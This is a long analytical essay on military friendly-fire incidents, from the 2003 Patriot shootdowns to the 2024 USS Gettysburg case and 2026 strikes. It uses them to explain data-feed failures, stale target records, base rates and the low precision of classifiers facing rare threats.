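The tactical director, who ran the air battle from the command post, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so returning a launcher to ready removed the last thing stopping the computer from firing. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure, and two missiles launched at once.

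The Post's account of the summary says the command centre ordered the launch and does not suggest a misunderstanding. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the summary gave no further details. Hawley's version explains more because it shows how an order that sounded like preparation could lead to a launch.

The accounts also differ on what the radar had detected. Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley says the track matched no real object and that investigators later traced it to electromagnetic interference. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that switches on its own radar seeker as it nears the target and destroys it by hitting it. According to Hawley, the seeker found no ballistic missile at the expected position and locked on to the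 nearby F/A-18.

If Hawley is right, the jet wasn't misidentified, because nobody had classified it. The fault lay earlier, in detection, so tighter rules for telling aircraft from missiles would have done little good. The agreement between the batteries would also have been weak evidence, because interference can affect several radars at once. Similarly, the five witnesses on Vincennes who remembered a descent had all listened to the same man, so their agreement was weak evidence too.

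Some evidence also supports Central Command's version. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a television journalist who had been embedded with the battalion, cites unnamed Army sources who said that the other F/A-18, which was still flying that night, also changed to a missile symbol on the screen of a battery about 100 miles to the south. That suggests the system was labeling real aircraft as missiles. Both things may have happened during the war. The battalion's data recorders were not working, so the question may never be settled.

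The southern battery had more time. Its officers had orders to launch, but they first checked the target's flight data to see whether it was moving as fast as a missile, and they held fire. The following day, Riggs's sources said, fifteen missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had shot down the F/A-18. The battery had lost contact with the command post and was allowed to fire on its own authority, but its officers no longer trusted the display and did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

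Before the invasion, Riggs had repeatedly seen false tracks appear on the battalion's screens in Kuwait. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations centre and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the journalists they had nearly fired at a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also had trouble with false tracks, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, according to an Army briefing that Riggs quotes. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them.

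### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

In a third incident, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an Iraqi one. Nobody was hurt, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). The Defense Science Board examined all three incidents together and warned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes. It identified three shortfalls.

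One factor was the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) mode, which "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the will or the money to fix it. With about 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 coalition flights, Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to occur eventually.

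The board also criticised the lack of a shared picture of the air. The communication links and the means of matching tracks between Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and Aegis ships were "simply not there", and a battery could be "very much alone". People tended to assume that these systems routinely exchanged data and matched their tracks.

The remaining shortfall was how the Army operated Patriot. The system ran largely automatically and crews were trained to trust the software, an approach that suits a heavy missile attack. In Iraq there were nine missiles to those 41,000 flights, a ratio that makes false alarms hard to avoid even for an accurate classifier. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

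Hawley accepts that this advice has limits. If many ballistic missiles arrive together, people who insist on checking each one will be too slow, and distrusting the machine can then get people killed, just as blind trust can. The board expected future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time, which is the hardest case for either mode.

### Warnings before the war

In 1992 Hawley was working at Fort Bliss in Texas, then home to the Army's air-defence school. He told the people who developed Patriot and its training that relying on the automatic mode would lead to trouble, but did not persuade them. He set out the argument in an unpublished paper based on existing research about people and automation. Meanwhile the Army was assigning less experienced soldiers to Patriot crews and giving them less training.

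After the shootdowns, Hawley gave the 1992 paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. One of the inquiry's technical specialists told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. The 1992 text is hard to check, and the version that Hawley and colleagues published in 2005 differs from it, since it discusses the 2003 war and cites later research. Hawley also concedes that specialists like him are good at predicting the kinds of error but poor at predicting when or how often they will occur.

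His 2007 review of two decades of Patriot assessments is stronger evidence because it rests on written records. A series of tests before the war had shown that the automatic logic sometimes misclassified tracks. The Army assumed operators would catch the mistakes and never tested whether they could. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it.

Hawley also criticizes his own profession. The Army's human-factors reviewers had concentrated on things like controls, displays and symbols, even as the operator's job changed from running the system to supervising it. When tests exposed human errors, officials tended to blame them on training and promise to deal with them later. None of the Patriot assessments that Hawley reviewed mentioned the Vincennes.

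### The reprimand

The Army's board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, arguing that there was enough evidence after the launch to justify aborting the missiles. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board's reasoning showed hindsight bias. He believed the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do and what their commanders encouraged. Central Command's spokeswoman later told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

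The southern battery's restraint partly supports the Army's board, because it suggests that a crew could use flight data to recognize a false missile. But that battery was farther from the supposed danger and had time to look, while the crews near Karbala believed a missile would hit them within seconds.

The Army's board said that Patriot was "too lethal" a system to give to crews with so little training. That lack of training explains why the director trusted the track, but it explains less well why an officer would not know, or not remember, which mode the batteries were in. Even for that mistake, part of the fault lies with whoever decided to combine automatic mode with launchers on standby, because it meant that a routine order to get ready could cause the batteries to fire.

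### What changed, and what it cost

The most drastic remedy was to withdraw Patriot units' authority to fire. Immediately after the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which controls the units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved the specific engagement. This made another mistaken launch much less likely, but it also largely disabled the defence against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. By luck, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, and Patriot did not fire again in the war. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in force.

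The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When Weapon Safe is on, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. This has the same effect as putting the launchers on standby, without the drawback. But it loses some of the speed that the automatic mode was meant to provide, and it required new tactics and more training.

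To add oversight, the Army tried moving the decision to fire from the two soldiers in the van to a larger team at the battalion, in a new Fire Coordination Center. The larger team would have more information, but it would need to agree within the few seconds available to respond to a ballistic missile. Hawley compares the new centre to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. A false report passed unchecked through the one on the Vincennes, so adding people does not guarantee that reports will be checked more carefully. The Army also added satellite radios at battalion level and changed the software that classifies tracks and matches them between radars.

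Training now includes incidents like those of 2003, and instructors show students how to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley found in 2017 that courses were not much longer than before, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. His team had demonstrated training in which expert operators coached crews through repeated practice. The results were good, and units gained access to the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method.

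The British remedies were cheaper. The RAF's commander recommended that every crew check after take-off that their aircraft's IFF was responding, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of failure. These measures would address the Tornado's fault but would not have helped the F/A-18.

In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software and the Fire Coordination Center with a unit of soldiers. Hawley, who helped to evaluate the trial, reported that simulated attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", along with dropped tracks and lost connections of the kind seen in 2003. The unit had been poorly prepared, so it is unclear how much of the trouble came from the equipment and how much from the training. Test conditions can also be harsher than war, and without published counts there is no way to tell whether the error rate had fallen.

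The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, concluded in 2010 that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training. In 2017 the Army tested software intended to reduce false tracks and improve identification. Patriot hit all five targets in the flight tests, but DOT&E judged, as it had in three earlier trials, that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements. A year later DOT&E reported new problems in how the system and its operators worked together, but the details are classified. DOT&E had also recommended a flight test against an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon Patriot had misclassified the Tornado as, but the Army had not carried it out as of the 2017 report.

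## What happens when identification data are missing or out of date?

When a Patriot computer misidentified a Tornado jet as a missile in 2003, it treated the lack of a reply from the jet's transponder, which was probably faulty, as evidence. Errors like this begin before any person or machine classifies anything, when a data feed fails or a record goes out of date and the people who depend on it continue to use it as if it were reliable.

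The best-documented recent case involves USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like Vincennes. Early on 22 December 2024, it fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet whose crew of two had just ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet and fell into the sea. The Navy released a heavily redacted report of its investigation in December 2025.

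### The night in the Red Sea

Gettysburg's equipment had been failing for weeks. Air Force Times' account of the 152-page report describes regular outages of Link 16, the radio network that American ships and aircraft use to share positions and other data. The ship's IFF had also broken down repeatedly, and the strike group had done very little about it.

The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the whole group but had operated with the other units on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A shortage of supply ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days.

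That evening the carrier's jets attacked the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been firing at ships in the Red Sea. Gettysburg's crew had taken no part in planning the strikes, and many of them did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. Link 16 then failed for about three hours. It came back more than two hours before the shooting, so the outage alone cannot explain it.

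The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised Gettysburg's captain enough that he called his superiors.

The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that, as those jets came home, the cruiser had a change of shift in its combat information centre and a malfunction in its IFF, while the E-2D Hawkeye, the group's radar surveillance aircraft, had a radar fault. A helicopter was also landing on Gettysburg, and the crew had to reduce the ship's main radar coverage until shortly before the shooting.

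Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on the cruiser came to believe that all the friendly aircraft had landed. Two of the F/A-18s still flying appeared on their screens as "unknown". Because the crew thought no friendly jets were in the air, unknown contacts heading for the carrier looked like an attack, and they mistook the two jets for cruise missiles.

They fired both missiles within about a minute. A voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us." On the carrier, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that had been labeled an enemy missile. Yet the battle watch captain, who oversaw the fight for the strike group's commander, did not give an order to cease fire or break off for almost five minutes. Gettysburg had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not shoot at it.

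### What the sailors did not know about their own equipment

Sailors told the investigators about several intermittent IFF faults. The display showed old data and failed to show replies in Mode 5, the current encrypted mode. IFF replies also did not match tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. The sailors on duty during the shootdown did not know that the IFF was not working, because reports of the faults had not travelled properly up the chain of command. Investigators attributed part of the error to "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly.

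A fuller but unofficial explanation came out several months before the report, in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, based it on accounts from people who knew parts of the story. He wrote that three types of message kept getting stuck in the ship's command computer: Mode 5 replies, the position reports that friendly aircraft send over Link 16, and reports from the sailors who identify aircraft by their radar signals. One of these sailors had correctly identified the jet, but he reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report went no further. CEC was also down, and the crew had not told anyone.

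Eyer also describes a safety lock in which the ship automatically sends the target a Mode 5 query before any launch, and a friendly reply blocks the missile. This works only if the reply gets through. Railway brakes, by contrast, are usually designed so that a loss of air pressure stops the train. A ship could in principle have a similar lock that prevented it from firing whenever its IFF was broken, but then a single fault during an attack would leave it unable to fire.

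According to Eyer, ships under attack that night had orders to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under such a rule, being labeled "unknown" is almost as dangerous as being labeled "hostile".

Eyer's account should be read with some caution because he relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the investigation ended. He also repeats a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16, which would place the Link 16 fault in the aircraft. But the official findings support his main point, listing IFF and the Link 16 position reports among the ship's deficiencies. A Navy officer also told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis.

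### How much was the captain's fault?

Investigators put most of the blame on the captain, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to the ship, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. They also faulted people up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too heavily on the ship's technology.

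The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group. It leaves out the technology. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed, which is hard to reconcile with its own mention of the IFF malfunction.

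Eyer thought that the Navy tends to sacrifice a captain to avoid awkward questions about everyone else. By his account, the command software had reached the ship with serious known faults that nobody had told the crew about. But he also wrote that at least one operator had received a friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landing, and that the crew might have avoided the shootdown by following the ship's procedures. Someone on the carrier also announced over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

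The equipment faults explain why the jets were "unknown", but not why the crew believed that all the aircraft had landed, a belief somebody could have checked by asking the carrier. Sailors who had seen the IFF fail for weeks had good reason to doubt it that night, even if nobody had told them about the latest fault.

### How a fault becomes evidence

A missing reply can mean that an aircraft has no friendly identification to send, or that the ship cannot receive or display what the aircraft sends. If the screen looks the same in both cases, a crew that assumes the system is working will mistake a fault on the ship for a sign of hostility.

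Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten approaching contacts is hostile, so the odds of hostility are 1 to 9. Hostile contacts never send a friendly reply. When the IFF is working, 5% of friendly aircraft also fail to reply.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly silence suggests that a contact is hostile. It is the chance that a hostile contact is silent divided by the chance that a friendly one is silent. With a working system, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. Multiplying the odds by 20 turns 1 to 9 into 20 to 9, a 69% chance that the silent contact is hostile. If the system has failed, every contact is silent, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 1 = 1 and the chance stays at 10%.

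The crew usually cannot be sure which case applies. If *q* is the probability that the system is down, a friendly aircraft is silent with probability *q* + 0.05(1 − *q*). The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by this probability.

| Chance that the IFF is down | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance that a silent contact is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 69% |
| 10% | 6.9 | 43% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 17% |
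| 100% | 1 | 10% |

Even a one-in-ten chance of a fault removes about two-thirds of the weight of the evidence. One in ten would have been a low estimate for a ship whose IFF had been failing for weeks.

A crew could easily test for a fault by checking whether aircraft it already knows to be friendly are replying. By the same arithmetic, if the chance of a fault is initially 10%, one silent friend raises it to 69% and two raise it to 98%. These figures assume that friendly aircraft fail to reply independently of one another and that the fault affects them all. An intermittent fault, like some of those on Gettysburg, would be harder to catch.

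Adding more identification systems helps less when they can fail together. Suppose that a jet sends no IFF reply and no Link 16 position, and that each silence has a likelihood ratio of 20. A crew that treats the silences as independent will multiply the ratios to get 400 and conclude with 98% confidence that the jet is hostile. But if both messages are stuck in the same computer, one fault caused both silences, and the correct ratio is 1. Eyer's account of the command computer describes this kind of shared failure.

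### Kuwait and Hormuz

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, in the first days of the US-Israeli war with Iran. *Iran war*, Abraham's overview in Gulf News, reports that US Central Command described the losses as apparent friendly fire by Kuwaiti air defences. Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones at the time, so the Kuwaitis had to look for several kinds of real target.

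The US Congressional Research Service also counts the three jets as losses to friendly fire. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported this count in September, when the reasons for the misidentification were still not public. The weapon is also uncertain. Analysts who studied images of the incident concluded that a missile from an F/A-18 fighter had hit at least one of the jets. Kuwait has both F/A-18s and ground-based missiles, so "air defences" could mean either. A fighter pilot and a missile crew work from different evidence, so until officials say who fired, nobody can tell whether a failed IFF exchange or a missing data link contributed.

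One day earlier, an undetected Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. It hit Port Shuaiba on 1 March without appearing on radar, and no alarm sounded, as Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026) reports. The Army concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties. Its investigators neither assigned blame nor recommended discipline, according to ABC News' *Army investigation into deadly Kuwait attack stops short of assigning blame* (2026).

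A missing signal made the sky look empty to the soldiers at Port Shuaiba when an enemy was in it, whereas on Gettysburg a missing signal had made friends look like enemies. No public evidence shows that the attack on the port made the Kuwaitis quicker to fire the next day.

The latest case is even less clear. An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, after Iran had launched drones and missiles at shipping and American forces. Two days later, Central Command preliminarily found that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The pilot was in good condition. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. A full investigation was still under way. An unnamed American official confirmed that American forces had fired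 on the jet, according to the Associated Press report *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026).

The same day, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". The new term covers any engagement of American or allied forces by their own side, so it doesn't show whether the other crew mistook the F-16 for an enemy or aimed at a real drone and endangered the F-16 by accident.

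### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that they killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, though other reports give different totals. The article summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an internal review that the Pentagon had not released.

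By these accounts, the error came from an old target record, not from bad aim or a missing signal. American intelligence had listed the site as a military facility years before. Commercial satellite images had since shown a change of use, and by 2018 they showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. These details come from *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of American press reports by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

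CNN reported in July that military personnel had ignored warnings about old entries in the database, according to Σγούρδου's *CNN* (2026), in the Greek edition of HuffPost. CNN also reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. If the warnings were as specific as this suggests, the Pentagon's problem was more a failure to act on information than a lack of it.

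The role of AI is disputed. Central Command used the Maven Smart System, a battlefield intelligence platform made by the American company Palantir. Officials told reporters that some of the command's staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

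Both statements could be true. The staff may have relied on the software for a check it was never meant to perform. The strike would then have involved over-reliance on AI without any error by an AI system. Nobody has publicly established whether Maven proposed the school as a target, ranked it or merely displayed it. People working from the same database without Maven would have seen the same wrong label, though they might have been less likely to assume it had already been checked.

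Unlike a silent transponder, an old record gives a definite answer, which used to be right. Suppose that 2% of the military sites in a database change to civilian use each year and nobody updates the entries. After ten years, only 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, of the original entries are still correct. The label "military" doesn't show how old an entry is, and an accurate missile will hit the listed building even if the entry is out of date.

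### What would input monitoring have to detect?

Monitoring input health means checking whether data are arriving, current and complete, separately from what they indicate about a target. The Navy redacted many of its conclusions about Gettysburg, so the checks below are inferences from the reported faults, not official recommendations.

| Fault | What the user sees | What a check would have to detect |
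|---|---|---|
| Old IFF data stay on the display | A normal picture | The age of each reply |
| Encrypted replies do not reach the display | A silent aircraft | A test signal or a known friend that fails to appear |
| Replies do not match up with tracks | A silent aircraft | A rise in replies that belong to no track |
| Friendly position reports stop | An unknown contact, or nothing | Aircraft that have taken off, have not landed and are not reporting |
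| Radar coverage shrinks for a time | A new track without a history | A known track that vanished near the same place |
| A target record is years old | A valid target | The date of the last check, and conflicting entries elsewhere |

Testing each component separately would miss several of these faults. A receiver can pass its test while a computer further along loses every message the receiver sends. Tests need to cover the whole path from the antenna to the screen where someone makes the decision. On Gettysburg, an indicator showing that Link 16 was working would have been little use after the network came back if position reports were still not getting through.

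The result also has to reach the person who may fire. A simple display has one label for a missing reply, but this person needs at least two, "no reply, system working" and "no reply, system not working". Software that combines several sources needs the same distinction, or it will count a dead feed as a negative result. For a database such as the one behind the Minab strike, the equivalent is an expiry date, after which someone must check a target again before anyone can approve an attack on it.

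Such warnings have drawbacks. Gettysburg's faults came and went for weeks, and crews soon start to ignore a warning light that is on most of the time. A ship under missile attack also cannot hold its fire every time its IFF fails. But knowing about the fault would still have given the crew a reason to seek evidence that did not pass through the same computer, such as a radio call to the carrier.

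Some failures would get past all these checks. A radar that is working properly can miss a drone that flies low or returns a weak echo, and no self-test will reveal the missed target. Input monitoring also helps little when data arrive promptly and in the right format but are false, as when an enemy imitates a friendly IFF reply.

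## Why does an accurate classifier raise mostly false alarms when enemies are rare?

Even when every data feed works and every record is up to date, a very accurate classifier will raise mostly false alarms if hostile objects are rare enough, because the small share of harmless objects it flags by mistake can outnumber the hostile objects it flags correctly.

### From hit rate to precision

A classifier's hit rate, *H*, is the share of hostile objects that it labels hostile. Its false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of friendly or neutral objects that it labels hostile. If the base rate is *π*, then out of *N* objects, *πN* are hostile and the classifier correctly flags *HπN* of them. It also wrongly flags *F*(1 − *π*)*N* of the harmless ones. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms gives the precision:

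precision = *πH* ÷ [*πH* + (1 − *π*)*F*]

This is Bayes' rule applied to a "hostile" label. The odds of hostility after the alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, *H* ÷ *F*.

The Defense Science Board's figures for 2003 are nine missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. A classifier that saw each missile and each flight once, with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would label 99.9% of all objects correctly. But it would flag about nine missiles and 41 friendly aircraft, so its precision would be only 18%. Most of its alarms would be false because friendly flights outnumber missiles by about 4,556 to 1, while the classifier is only 990 times as likely to flag a missile as a friendly aircraft.

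| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 4 | 9 | 68% |
| 0.001% | 0.4 | 9 | 96% |

A perfect hit rate would barely change the 18%. When enemies are this rare, nearly all the possible improvement comes from lowering the false-alarm rate.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect in a financial setting where they could check every alarm. Their detector looked for sudden jumps in stock-index futures that might mark an official announcement, such as new inflation figures. On a list of dates that all had announcements, every alarm was correct. On a list where 82% of dates did, precision was 91%. On a list where only about 10% did, precision was 18%, well below the 95% or so that averaging the first two results would suggest.

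Bayes' rule predicted that last figure almost exactly, but the match is less impressive than it sounds because Huang and colleagues took the hit rate from the same list. More usefully, their counts show that the detector's false-alarm rate was similar, at 31% and 35%, on the two lists where it could be measured. It could not be measured on the list made up entirely of real announcements, and a missile-defence test that presents only missiles would have the same flaw.

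Medical image classifiers have the same problem. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect early cancerous changes in images of the oesophagus. The winning system ranked a random diseased image above a random healthy one 92% of the time. When its threshold was set to catch 90% of the diseased images, 32% of the images it flagged were diseased, on a test set where 12% of all images were. The organisers then resampled the set to one diseased image per hundred healthy ones, which they considered more realistic. The share of flagged images that were diseased fell to 3.5%, and none of the eleven teams reached 4%.

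### The real record from 2003

Patriot did much better than the hypothetical classifier. Nine of the eleven American engagements were against missiles, a precision of 82%. The other two were against friendly jets, a false alarm rate of about 1 in 20,000 over 41,000 flights.

But the 82% counts only engagements and leaves out the false missiles that crews saw on their screens but did not fire at, so the computer's own precision was lower by an unknown amount. Two events are also too few to establish a rate, since a standard 95% interval runs from about 1 in 170,000 flights to 1 in 5,700. If Hawley is right that the track in the F/A-18 case matched no real object, that alarm shouldn't be counted as a misclassified flight.

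The count of nine missiles also understates the threat. US Central Command said that Patriot crews did not engage another six because of where they would land, according to Boese in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003) cites an Army report that documents 23 Iraqi launches. Using 23 instead of nine would double the imaginary classifier's precision to 36%, so most of its alarms would still be false.

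Measuring errors per flight can make almost any system look good. In Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*, an Army officer said Patriot had not engaged 99.8% of the more than 15,800 flights over Iraq by mid-April. With two jets shot down, the share was actually 99.99%. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a critic, objected to the statistic. Her objection was reasonable, because the figure would still have been 99.9% if Patriot had shot down nine friendly jets, one for every missile it engaged.

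A flight is also the wrong unit because Patriot classifies tracks, and may do so many times during one flight. Some aircraft never came near a battery, while others passed several. The Defense Science Board's estimate is consistent with two million observations. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of error, the expected number of false alarms would be two, and the chance of at least one would be 86%. A classifier that is right about friendly aircraft 99.9999% of the time could therefore produce a record much like the real one.

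This assumes that the errors are independent, which they are not. A jet with a dead transponder looks suspicious every time, and so does a jet on a steep approach to an airfield until it levels off. Errors therefore concentrate on a few aircraft. If errors were independent, requiring two hostile readings in a row would cut an error rate of one in a thousand to one in a million, but a second reading from the same sensor does little to protect these aircraft.

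### How strong must the evidence be before firing?

Low precision does not prove that a crew should hold fire, because the two kinds of error may have very different costs. Let *p* be the probability that an object is hostile, given all the evidence. Let *M* be the cost of leaving a hostile object alone and *A* the cost of attacking a friendly one. Holding fire has an expected cost of *pM*, and firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*. Firing is the better choice when

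*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > *A* ÷ *M*

By Bayes' rule, the left side equals the prior odds of hostility times the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Dividing both sides by the prior odds gives the threshold:

likelihood ratio > (friends ÷ foes) × (*A* ÷ *M*)

If missing a missile is as bad as shooting down a friendly jet, then at the 2003 ratio of friendly aircraft to missiles, the crew should fire only when the evidence is at least 4,556 times as likely to come from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. The imaginary classifier's alarm is only 990 times as likely, so the crew should wait. If missing a missile is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 456 and the crew should fire, even though four out of five such shots would be at friends. The decision changes when missing a missile is about 4.6 times as bad, and a commander who fears a chemical warhead landing on a crowded camp could easily consider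 it worse than that.

This is a crude model. *M* should include only the harm that firing would prevent, so it is smaller if the interceptor might miss or the missile is heading for empty desert. The model also leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence.

In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) derive an equivalent rule for medicine, stated as a probability. In the notation used here, the rule is to act when *p* exceeds *A* ÷ (*A* + *M*). If a missed missile is ten times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or 9%. One advantage of this form is that the threshold depends only on *A* and *M*. The base rate affects *p* instead, so a change in the enemy's activity requires a new estimate of *p* but not a new threshold.

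The harm from an error can also change. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes the work of Larry Lewis, an analyst who argues that an unmanned system can use "tactical patience". If only a machine is at risk, *M* is smaller, and the system can wait or move closer for a better look.

Brookings also quotes an Army manual under which Patriot crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. That makes sense given the harm a mistake could do and the time available to decide. But it would not have helped the Tornado, because the computer had labelled it a missile.

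### When a 99% score means 2%

Neural networks usually produce a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability, but whether it is one depends on the mixture of examples in the training data. A network trained on the 2003 mixture could be right 99.98% of the time by calling everything friendly. Developers often avoid this by training the network on equal numbers of each class. Flores and colleagues note that developers of many medical models deliberately use training data that is more balanced than the data the models will process in practice.

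Training on equal numbers of hostile and friendly examples builds in a base rate of 50%. A "hostile" score of 99% then means odds of 99 to 1, and since the training odds were even, the likelihood ratio is 99. At the 2003 base rate, the odds become 99 to 4,556, a probability of about 2%. For the object to be as likely hostile as friendly, the score would have to reach 99.98%, which a screen that rounds to whole numbers would show as 100%.

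The remedy, prior correction, uses the same arithmetic:

corrected odds = reported odds × (real-world odds ÷ training odds)

On a logarithmic scale, this means adding the same constant to every score. In the example, it means subtracting 8.4, the natural logarithm of 4,556. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses such a shift for medical triage. The constant is set so that the average corrected score equals the share of positive cases in a labelled pilot sample. The labels can take a long time to arrive, since one outcome the paper mentions is a patient's status after two years.

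Prior correction assumes that the proportions of the classes have changed but that each class still looks the same as it did in training. It fails if the enemy starts using a new drone or friendly pilots change their approach routes. It also requires the original scores to be calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the objects with a score of 70% are hostile. Calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful. A computer that gave every contact in 2003 a score of 0.02% would have been almost perfectly calibrated but would never have picked out a missile.

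### Where does the base rate come from?

Nobody knew the 2003 base rate until the war was over. Software can try to estimate a base rate from unlabelled data. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment*, a 2025 study of 30 medical classification tasks, found that ignoring a change in the base rate could badly distort calibration, thresholds and performance estimates. It also found that software could estimate the new rate reliably and adjust the classifier without new labels.

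That is encouraging for hospitals, but very rare targets are harder to count because a small mistake about the false-alarm rate can badly distort the estimate. Suppose the imaginary classifier's false-alarm rate is really 0.12%, but its operators believe it is 0.1%. It will raise about 58 alarms. The operators will attribute 41 of these to error and infer that there were about 17 missiles, nearly double the actual nine. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own method for estimating performance from unlabelled data. When the positive class is extremely rare, it recommends treating the estimate as only indicative and checking it against a modest labelled sample.

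*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) resampled five public text datasets to simulate changes in how common each class was, then corrected the scores of a commercial model called Jev, using only the model's own average predictions as a stand-in for its training mixture. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech, where the model had been worst calibrated. It had no significant effect on the other three datasets. Recalibrating with labelled examples reduced the gap far more. The simulated shifts were fairly moderate, among 3 to 22 options, and far less extreme than one missile in 4,500 flights.

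In combat, labels are scarce and arrive late. A battery that holds fire may never learn what it was looking at.

### Declining to answer

A classifier can also abstain when it is unsure and pass the case to a person or another sensor. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for when to abstain. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) summarises it as a confidence threshold set by the penalty for abstaining.

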